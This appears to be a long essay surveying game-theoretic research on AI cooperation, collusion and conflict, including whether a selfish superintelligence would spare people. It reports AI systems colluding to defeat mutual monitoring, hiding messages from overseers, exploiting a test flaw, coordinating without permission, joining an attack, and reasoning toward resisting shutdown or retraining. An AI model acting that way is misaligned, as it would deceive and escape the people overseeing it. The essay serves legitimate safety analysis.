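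A better commitment is to refuse unfair demands some of the time. If Column accepts a demand for 8 only 60 per cent of the time, Row gets 4.8 on average by insisting, less than the 5 it would get by being flexible. Column can then avoid conflict with any reasonable partner while giving nobody a reason to make unfair demands. But the two must have similar ideas of what is fair. If Row sincerely thinks it deserves 8 because it contributed more, both may refuse to yield and end up fighting. Clever agents could avoid this by discussing fairness before binding themselves, provided that neither was afraid to wait.

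### When people need AI systems to compete

Cooperation between sellers often means higher prices for buyers. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. With two sellers and a cost of 1 per unit, competition would have led to a price of about 1.47. A joint monopoly would have charged about 1.92, and each seller's profit would have been about half as high again as under competition. The algorithms could not communicate and were not instructed to collude, yet their profits typically ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both prices then gradually went back up.

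Those algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that agents built on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, with no training on the market. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. Agents charged less when their instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, but their prices were still above the competitive level.

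Something similar has probably happened in real markets. Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues describe, the software raised margins by 28 per cent where two stations competed, and by 9 per cent across all markets with more than one station.

Collusion between AI systems is more dangerous when people rely on the systems to watch one another than when it raises petrol prices. Suppose a developer has two AI systems check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's misconduct. If each would gain by reporting, but both would prefer that neither did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping quiet. People then want the systems to defect, and anything that helps agents cooperate in such a dilemma, such as a shared history or readable code, makes misconduct less likely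 to be reported.

Duclaux and colleagues studied their programs with this case in mind. As they let the programs learn more about one another, cooperation increased at every level of caution they tested, apart from narrow exceptions. They conclude that developers should pay attention to how much AI systems can find out about each other. A developer could limit this by, for instance, using unrelated models as monitors or keeping the systems' records separate. But secrecy between AI systems makes conflict harder to avoid, so collusion and conflict call for opposite measures. People can avoid part of this trade-off if they can see the systems' reasoning and messages while the systems cannot see each other's.

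Hidden messages would defeat that arrangement. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model tried to hide information in harmless-looking text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-2 could not do this, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time and GPT-4 26 per cent. These models are old, and the rise in success rates from one to the next is a concern.

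Copies of one model might be able to collude without exchanging messages. An agent facing its own copy can reason that the copy will probably choose as it does, so its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. If the chance of a matching choice is m, cooperating in the usual prisoner's dilemma is worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m), so cooperating looks better when m is above about 71 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's. But an AI that accepted the argument would collude with its copies even if the argument were unsound.

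In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported on AI agents that had coordinated without permission during a test. Duclaux and colleagues note that some of these agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

### Would misaligned AI systems unite against people?

If several AI systems have goals that conflict with people's and with one another's, people might hope to play them off against each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thinks this would fail because sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent". According to Assadi, the usual reasoning is that such systems could alter themselves so that they had to keep their promises, and could share their code to prove it. Thane Ruthenis makes a "common-sense case" for such an alliance in a post that Raemon and Dakara list on the Alignment Forum page *Multipolar Scenarios*. The systems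 would also share an obvious interest, since people can shut down or retrain any of them.

Assadi doubts we can be confident of this, for the same reasons that real code is hard to trust. Two systems that want to deceive people may be just as willing to deceive each other, and each knows this about the other.

Suppose people control 80 units of resources and two AI systems control 10 each. If the systems joined forces, they would have a 70% chance of defeating people and dividing all 100 units equally, but they would lose everything if they failed. Each expects 35 units from the alliance, so people would have to offer one of them more than 35 to expose the plot. But suppose one system thinks its partner would turn on it after the victory and leave it with 20. The alliance is then worth only 14 units to that system, so an offer of 15 would be enough.

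The AI systems' ability to commit to each other matters a great deal, and so does people's ability to commit to rewarding a system that exposes a plot. Once the plot had failed, people might be tempted to shut down the system that warned them, and a system that foresaw this would stay in the alliance. People have one advantage, because they can build a record of keeping such promises before much is at stake. But they have to do it while they are still strong enough to reward the informer and punish the plotters.

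An alliance is also less likely if even one capable system would act against systems that attack people. One of Glass's strategies, "Chivalry", treats each player as that player would treat someone who is always generous, so it takes everything from those who would exploit the generous. With 60 units at stake and diminishing value for each extra unit, Glass calculates that exploiting generous players is worthwhile only if they outnumber protectors by more than about five to one. Chivalry came third of the nine strategies, so protecting others did not lower its score much. But those protectors could punish an exploiter by refusing to share, which would not deter an AI that needed nothing from them.

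## Whether a selfish superintelligence would have reason to spare people

Even a superintelligence that nobody could threaten might have a reason to keep people alive, because it might want something they make. Thompson (2026) builds four models on this idea in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. In each, a selfish superintelligence wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson generally weakens people's position from one model to the next and asks whether the AI would still stop short of taking everything.

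### When people can punish the AI or leave it

At first, the government is strong enough to punish the AI. Suppose the AI gains 100 by stealing zinc and 60 by buying it, but loses 50 if the government punishes it. People lose 80 from the theft. If they would lose only 30 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will do it. The AI expects this, so it buys the zinc. If they would lose 90 by punishing the AI, they will put up with the theft, so the AI steals.

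Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can move part of their production to a rival's territory. This follows the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that towns compete for residents because people can move to wherever the taxes and services suit them best. An AI that seized everything would drive people away and lose future income, so a patient one takes only part of what they produce. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

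People gain by fleeing only if the rival AI takes less, as Thompson assumes, and the AI systems could remove this protection by colluding. People also can't take land or minerals with them, so an AI that mainly wants those may prefer that they leave.

### An AI that rules alone

Even if people cannot leave, they may be worth more to the AI alive. Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a bandit who settles down and rules a territory has a reason to tax people instead of robbing them of everything, because his future income depends on what they produce.

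In Thompson's version, the AI can seize everything at once and get S. People then have little reason to work, so it gets only s in each later period. Or it can tax them and get T in every period. With a discount factor of δ, these choices are worth:

- Taxing for ever: T/(1 − δ)
- Seizing everything: S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that taxing is at least as good when T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, or

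δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, an AI that seizes everything gains 60 immediately and loses 30 in every later period. For restraint to be worthwhile, the discount factor must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67. The condition has the same form as the one for cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that the deterrent is the fall in output rather than retaliation.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition because it would not age and could keep backups of itself. If each period lasted a year, it would prefer seizure only if it valued next year's income at less than two-thirds of this year's. Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that such a short horizon could make a powerful AI more predatory.

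The AI might even limit its own power. If it could commit to a fixed tax, people would have more reason to invest, and it might collect more in the long run. Thompson notes that some human rulers have accepted limits for this reason.

Life under such an AI could still be terrible. Thompson accepts that the model also describes slavery, in which the AI would provide food, health care and education only as far as they raised output. The AI would also have no reason to keep people alive if their work was worth less than their upkeep. If a tenth of humanity could produce nearly all the zinc, the AI might have reason to spare only that tenth, and billions of people could die without humanity becoming extinct.

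### Refusing to produce until paid

In Thompson's last model, the AI can take from people only once, so it gains nothing by preserving their future output. The model's solution comes from *Trading with Bandits* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade and banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People in the model produce only enough to live on, which leaves little to steal, so if the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance.

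Suppose zinc is worth 50 to the AI after it has paid, while ignoring people and looking elsewhere is worth 40. Since the zinc arrives later, the AI pays in advance only if it gives the later payoff at least 80 per cent (40/50) of the weight of an immediate one. If it is less patient, it ignores people, who stay poor but alive. Thompson describes people as worse off here than under taxation, but by the model's payoffs, people paid in advance do better than people who pay the tax.

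In the model, the AI can pay people, steal from them or ignore them, but it cannot force them to work. An AI strong enough to take whatever it liked could also threaten to kill anyone who refused to produce. Thompson assumes that people who produce almost nothing own too little to be worth stealing from, but they still take up land. If that land were worth more to the AI than the effort of clearing them off it, refusing to work would not save them.

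Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

### When machines can do the work

That conclusion also depends on human output being worth keeping. Thompson's taxation model does not let the AI replace people with machines, but this option is easy to add. Suppose the AI seizes everything and then uses machines to produce M in each later period, instead of collecting s from discouraged people. Replacing s with M in the taxing condition gives

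δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − M)

as long as M is below T. With S at 100 and T at 40, the results are:

| What the machines yield each period (M) | Discount factor needed for the AI to keep taxing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.8 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | None is enough |

Once the machines produce as much as the tax brings in, the AI gains 60 by seizing everything and loses nothing afterwards, so being patient no longer gives it a reason to spare people.

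Patience can make a selfish AI more likely to replace people. Suppose removing people and building machines to replace them takes 100 units of resources, and the machines yield 50 a period. The AI gets nothing in the first period and 50 in each later one, compared with a steady 40 from taxing people. If its discount factor is above 0.8, it replaces them. A less patient AI keeps taxing them, so in this case making the AI care less about the future would protect people.

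In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, makes a similar argument without the algebra. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner. He observes that cows survive partly because we cannot yet make anything more useful out of the same material.

But M should include only what machines could produce with resources that people would otherwise use. If there is enough land and energy for both, the AI can run its machines and also tax people. So even if its machines are better workers than people, the AI has a reason to remove people only if they are using resources the machines need.

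Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs no human products but harms people as a side effect, for instance through pollution, and suggests that people could pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them, or how they could keep it from taking the payment and continuing to pollute.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

People might remain useful even to an AI that was better than them at everything. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, which depends on what each worker gives up to do a job. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but she would give up $500 of legal work to do the taxes herself, so she hires Betty.

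The economist Noah Smith has argued that people could keep well-paid jobs for the same reason. AI systems would have such valuable uses for their computing power that they would leave many other tasks to people.

However, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes, the theory of comparative advantage explains who should do which task, not what anyone earns. Suppose a day of human work saves an AI computing power worth $10. The AI will pay at most $10 for that work. If the worker's food, housing and energy cost $6 a day, the AI can pay enough for the worker to live on. If AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until the same things cost $30, the AI and the worker could both still gain from trading, but the worker would starve. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* adds that cheaper computing could also push wages down. If the same computing power cost only $1, the AI would pay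 at most $1 for the day's work.

According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, Smith accepts that AI could make energy too expensive for people. He expects governments to prevent this by limiting AI's energy use or taxing its owners. He may be right, but people would then survive because governments could still control AI, not because of comparative advantage.

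Many writers compare people to horses, whose numbers fell after the car arrived. *AGI will not make labor worthless* rejects the comparison because people, unlike horses, can specialise in work that complements AI and will own the wealth that automation creates. Ownership could matter more than wages. If AI systems bid up the price of land, landowners can live on the rent. But the more valuable the land becomes, the more an AI would gain by taking it, so ownership helps only if the AI respects property rights.

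Salib and Goldstein think that whether a selfish AI would spare people depends largely on what it is short of. An AI short of energy would not want to hire people, because they would use more energy than its own machines for the same job. It would do better to take the world's power supply and let people starve. An AI short of computer chips might pay people well to maintain its servers, since people can live without advanced chips. An AI that wanted to discover prime numbers could always use more computing power, because there are infinitely many primes.

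The resource an AI is short of can change. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI short of energy might develop fusion power and then be limited by chips instead. It could then build enough chip factories to run short of energy again.

### Whether it would leave us a little sunlight

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a superintelligence would not necessarily leave Earth alone just because the solar system has plenty of other resources, though some people hope it would. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. It would give up less than half a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily spare the money, but he would need a reason to give it to you.

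Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy the sunlight. Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit, even if he would enjoy it that much, because he can get another for less elsewhere. Comparative advantage does not solve the problem, because it assumes that both sides keep their land and stay alive. For example, Europeans did not always gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

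A single AI that wanted all the sunlight would be enough to deprive people of it. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more persistent systems because those are more useful. As an example of persistence, he cites a 2024 hacking test in which the program that OpenAI's o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test and used it to start a new copy of the program that revealed the answer.

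In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter gave a counterexample from the board game Hex. A program trained only to win often took a slow route to victory once a win was certain. Penalising long games either had no effect or made the program play worse. A system can therefore persist in solving a problem without trying to finish as fast as possible, though the slow route still ends in a win.

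Matthew Barnett objected in the same discussion that Yudkowsky had shown only that trade might fail, not that violence would benefit the AI. An AI that attacked people would face resistance and might lose the trust of other AI systems. Even small losses would be a reason not to attack if they exceeded what the AI gained. Barnett pointed out that the United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but has no good reason to. Others replied that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anyone could respond, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. They added that extra energy early on could help it reach distant stars that would otherwise move out of range as the universe expands.

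Another reply was that Arnault does give money away, including about $100 million to charity by one commenter's estimate. Similarly, a superintelligence that cared even slightly about people might spare them. Replying to Soares, Paul Christiano estimated that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. People spend more than a trillionth of their income on many things they barely care about, so even a very weak preference for sparing people could be enough.

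The argument that a selfish superintelligence would spare people is strongest if the AI gets less satisfaction from each extra unit of resources, as people do with money. If it valued its trillionth star as much as its first, having more stars would not make it more willing to give up Earth's resources, and it would spare Earth only if it valued people more than whatever else it could do with those resources.

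An AI that cares even slightly about people is not selfish in the strict sense used here, and Soares was writing about an AI that doesn't care about them at all. In his reply, Christiano therefore questions how likely a completely selfish AI is. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He also worries that an AI might care about something that only resembles people and replace us with that.

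An indifferent AI might also kill people because they could build a rival superintelligence. Carl Shulman replied that the AI could guard against this using few resources, by assigning several AI police to each person.

Christiano still thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He thought the most likely reason was war between AI systems. He guessed that keeping Earth habitable might delay an AI's expansion by about a month. The delay would make almost no difference in the long run, but a rival could use the month to win the war. Competing AI systems could therefore be unwilling to spare people, even if they cared slightly about them.

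Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* likewise says that a takeover by misaligned AI would probably kill a large share of humanity but is unlikely to cause literal extinction. A commenter on Soares's post gave a 50 per cent chance that such a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered the estimate to about 20 per cent. These are personal judgements, like Christiano's.

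### Giving AI systems contracts and property

People could also try to make trade more attractive to AI before it becomes powerful enough to ignore them. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies already can. They focus on AI systems roughly as capable as people, so the systems might win a war against humans but could not be sure of winning.

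The law currently treats an AI as its developer's property. If the AI's goals only partly match the developer's, the developer has a reason to replace it with an AI whose goals match better. The AI has a reason to resist, and the government would support the developer. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can either ignore the other or attack by trying to disable it permanently. Switching off or retraining the AI counts as an attack by people.

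| | AI ignores people | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore the AI | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| People attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with legal penalties would change little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A promise never to shut it down would not be credible, because people would have to give something up to keep it and would be tempted to break it later.

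Another problem with a contract not to attack is that an attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 from every deal, so after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more deals. With enough discounting, however, no number of deals would be worth more than conquest. An endless series of deals worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one deal to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. For an agent that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, one deal a day would be worth about 10,400, but one a week only about 1,500. Trade therefore has to be frequent or valuable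 enough to compete with conquest.

The model also fixes the value of a successful attack at 5,000, while the gains from trade keep growing. But a victorious AI could keep producing with everything it had taken, so its gains could grow too. As when machines replace people, peace is better for the AI only if it can earn more alongside people than without them.

If trade is valuable enough, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Suppose long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side. The AI should choose peace only if it thinks people are at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still take what AI systems produce. Giving up that income would show that people were serious about cooperating.

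They support their proposal with evidence that trade promotes peace. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. But the people in these cases could hurt one another and had much to offer one another, which might not be true of people and a superintelligence.

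The main danger Salib and Goldstein see in their proposal is that AI systems could use their wealth to become powerful enough to stop needing people. They would make the rights conditional, so an AI could lose its property if it bought weapons or political influence, or improved itself without human oversight. It would have no right to copy itself and no general right to privacy. People could also prepare a system that would destroy advanced chip production if an AI took over, so that it would gain less by attacking. All this has to be in place before an AI has no use for people and can defeat them with little loss to itself. Salib and Goldstein think such an AI would kill people whether or not it had rights.

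### Relying on law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks law could protect people even after their work has lost its value. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, he compares a future run by far more capable machines to a foreign country where you plan to retire. You would mainly need your neighbours to respect your property, not to share your values or want your skills. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on their savings if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with people.

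A purely selfish agent might have good reasons to obey the law. In the LessWrong discussion, Barnett describes a man who cares about nobody else but obeys the law because he wants business partners and does not want to go to prison. His behavior looks much like any other citizen's. Barnett argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that AI systems with goals unlike ours could likewise get jobs and trade within existing institutions if they had legal rights.

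The man obeys because other people can punish him. Another commenter, Tomás B., doubted that today's laws and property rights would survive superintelligence, since rights last only as long as those with power support them. A superintelligence might also persuade voters to change the law so that it could take people's property legally.

Hanson's best answer is that AI systems would need the law to deal with one another. Suppose people own 1 per cent of all wealth, and seizing it would cost AI systems 2 per cent of their own wealth because they would trust one another less. They would then do better to leave people alone. If people owned 30 per cent and the loss were the same, AI systems would gain by taking it. People might therefore be safer with a small share of a very rich economy, as in Hanson's retirement example.

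Hanson's argument works only if AI systems would see an attack on human property as a threat to their own. They might instead agree that the law protects only AI systems. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese, because the Inquisition could imprison a debtor and leave the debt unpaid. The seizures damaged trust, as Hanson's argument requires, but this did not save the accused merchants. A single AI with no equals would have even less reason to keep the law, because it would have no other AIs' trust to lose.

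## How language-model agents behave when private and group interests conflict

Hanson's argument supposes that AI systems would recognize what they stood to lose by breaking trust and act accordingly. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but researchers have placed language models in many small games where an agent can gain at the group's expense. These games can provide evidence about whether more capable models cooperate less. If they did, stronger agents would be both more able and more willing to do harm.

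### Fish, tokens and a shared battery

In an early experiment, *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five agents a lake much like the one in the earlier example, with fish that doubled every month up to 100 tons. Their simulation, GovSim, also had two versions with the same arithmetic, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Each month the agents privately chose how much to take, then saw what everyone had taken and talked it over. A run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months.

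Most of the fifteen models used up the shared resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it in 53 per cent of runs, and none of the smallest models ever did. The failures seemed to come more from poor foresight than greed. Models that were better at predicting what others would do sustained the resource for longer, and agents did significantly better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. But selfishness did make things worse, as the success rate fell to 33 per cent when a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents.

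These models are long out of date, but in 2024 greater capability seemed to help. Evidence from 2025 seemed to show the opposite. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share one fund, a token put into it returns about 0.23 to the giver and 1.37 to the other six combined, so giving benefits the group but leaves the giver worse off. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or fine one another.

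The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Type | Average contribution out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
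| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

The instructions did not give the agents a goal, yet o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would "maximize my own payoff". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can lead models to make choices that are individually rational but collectively harmful.

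The table doesn't quite establish that reasoning makes models contribute less. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else about how OpenAI trained them could explain their lower contributions. And o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned harder, although its high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the figure for o1-preview.

People who had played a similar game contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as the best model, but they used fines more often than rewards to encourage cooperation. Every model preferred rewards, and GPT-4o never fined anyone. A determined free-rider might easily exploit such agents.

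*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) helps separate selfishness from short-sightedness. The researchers gave four agents a shared store of electricity that refilled like a fish stock, fastest when half full. They told each agent to keep its own power on throughout the run and warned that heavy use could reduce later capacity for everyone. The agents could not talk to each other. After using their own supplies, they still needed a total of 11 kilowatt-hours each round.

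GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the electricity store when it could refill by 11 kilowatt-hours or more. When it could refill by at most 9.2, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The store refilled more slowly as it emptied, by 9.2 kilowatt-hours when half full but only 6.9 when a quarter full, which sped up the decline. The agents could have prevented this by switching off some appliances early. Instead, they met their needs at first and then had to buy electricity from the grid, nearly all of it in the second half of the run.

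Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what four purely selfish agents would do. Agents with a discount factor of 0.95 would preserve the store, while slightly less patient agents, with a factor of 0.90, would drain it much as the models did. So selfishness alone does not account for the collapse. The calculation covers only simple fixed-proportion strategies, and the models may have planned badly rather than cared little about the future. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46 to 10 per cent, but made no clear difference to the other two models.

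### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested agents whose private and group interests did not conflict. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece and kept its own copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by asking for what it needed, sending what others asked for and submitting finished work. The researchers took this total as the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of it, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent.

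A low score could mean that agents would not share information, or that they were bad at asking for it and handing in their work. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, any shortage of information had to come from agents failing to send it. When software answered all the requests, agents could not withhold anything, so a low score meant they were bad at making requests or handing in work.

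| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

By this test, o3 was unwilling to cooperate despite being competent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing but incompetent. The agents' private notes support this reading of o3. About 39 per cent of o3's notes contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. It described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", though the game had no market and bargaining only slowed everyone down. A purely selfish agent would have had no reason to refuse to share information,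 since it would have lost nothing by sending it.

The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It did far worse with automated requests than when it made its own, and in the ordinary game it answered 95 per cent of the requests it received. An unwilling agent would have refused in both cases. Perhaps the large number of automated requests confused it. If so, the test does not separate the two causes as cleanly as it seems to.

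Unwillingness was also easy to reduce. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth of a finished task, nearly tripled o3's output and brought it to about half the ceiling. Instructions that spelled out the best policy, including sending information on request, raised o3's output by 83 per cent. For GPT-5-mini, the instructions worked better than the bonus.

The paper's data show no trend towards less cooperation among more capable models, although its title suggests one. Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance in the game was slightly positive, at 0.16, with a p-value of 0.71. If capability made no difference, a correlation at least that far from zero would still occur 71 per cent of the time. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini, but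 one pair doesn't show that stronger models generally do worse.

Results from models released in late 2026 suggest the opposite pattern, at least when they lose nothing by sharing. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in groups of five copies. Each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions after trying only eight inputs for each. All five had the same functions, so they could do better by pooling results, but nobody told them this. The instructions mentioned a message board without asking anyone to use it, and the researchers scored each agent only on its own predictions.

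Stronger models tended to post more. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Luna posted nothing, GPT-5.6 Terra about 7 messages per run, GPT-6.1 Sol 28 and GPT-6 Astra 35. Google's Gemini 4 Argon posted 29 and gained the most, raising its average score from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1. Argon's agents agreed early on who would try which inputs, whereas in one run the researchers examined closely, Astra's agents began sharing only after using up most of theirs. Capability did not fully explain how much a model posted. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did almost as well as Argon when working alone but posted only about 5 messages, and its Claude Opus 5.5 posted none.

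The stronger agents also posted more messages when they discovered that they had the same functions. With 16 tries per function, Sol's agents posted about 32 messages per run after first reading a colleague's message when they had the same functions, compared with about 8 when their functions were all different.

This is good evidence that capable agents can find ways to help one another, but weak evidence that they are unselfish. An agent gave up nothing by posting and could get useful data in return, so a selfish agent would have posted too. Such cooperation is also not always good for people. Pricing agents that keep prices high, for example, are cooperating in the same sense. Eichhorn and colleagues designed the experiment after an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined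 an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### When helping comes at a price

Selfishness is easier to see when an agent must give something up to help. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), each agent chose between earning 0.35 on its own task and paying to look up a hidden danger in its partner's task. In the simplest version, the lookup guaranteed a team prize of 1, which the two agents divided in proportions that Malenfant varied. An agent gains by helping only if its share of the prize is greater than 0.35 plus the cost of the lookup. If its share is 0.4 and the lookup costs 0.1, an agent that helps ends up with 0.3 instead of 0.35, while its partner receives 0.6.

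GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private interest almost exactly. It never helped when helping would have lowered its overall payoff by 0.05, and always helped when helping would have raised it by 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 also changed its behaviour near the break-even point, but it helped in 46 per cent of the cases where helping lowered its payoff. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98 per cent of such cases. All three models had correctly identified which choice gave them the higher payoff, so miscalculation does not explain Fable's choices. Fable sometimes acknowledged the loss in its explanations and gave priority to protecting its partner.

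These results do not show that Sol is selfish and Fable kind. Malenfant treats the private payoff as the agent's assigned objective, so Sol may only have been doing what it was assigned to do. Fable was generous when its help was certain to work, but it mostly kept to its own task in a fuller version of the game, where success depended on a partner whose behaviour was not fixed in advance. In that version, Fable looked up the danger 56 per cent of the time when looking was free, 6 per cent when it took 0.15 off its payoff and never when it took off 0.40. With the 0.15 deduction, two agents that both helped could have earned 0.50 each instead of 0.35.

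### Paying up whatever the risk

Other models cooperate largely regardless of what it achieves. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the collective-risk game, which other researchers had devised to study climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps their remaining units. If it falls short, a disaster destroys all those units with probability p.

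If all six players contribute their fair share of 20 units, each keeps the other 20 for certain. If one player contributes nothing instead, the pool falls short, and that player keeps its 40 units with probability 1 − p. Contributing nothing is therefore worth 40(1 − p) on average, which is more than 20 whenever p is below 0.5. Unequal shares don't lower this threshold. A player does better by contributing nothing if its share exceeds 40p, so the six will contribute at most 240p in total. Reaching the 120-unit target is therefore an equilibrium only if p is at least 0.5.

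When the risk is below 50 per cent, the group does better by paying nothing than by meeting the target. At a risk of 10 per cent, players who all pay nothing expect to keep 36 units each, compared with 20 if they meet the target. Above 50 per cent, the game resembles a stag hunt, because paying fair shares is best for everyone but everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium.

A strategic player should therefore respond to the risk, but most of the five models Huynh and colleagues tested did not. Four paid about 20 units at every level of risk above zero, and Grok 4.20 paid much more. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk. The researchers then changed the instructions to say that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

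| Average paid out of 40 | No risk, usual instructions | No risk, told that only own payoff matters | 10% risk, same instruction | 90% risk, same instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

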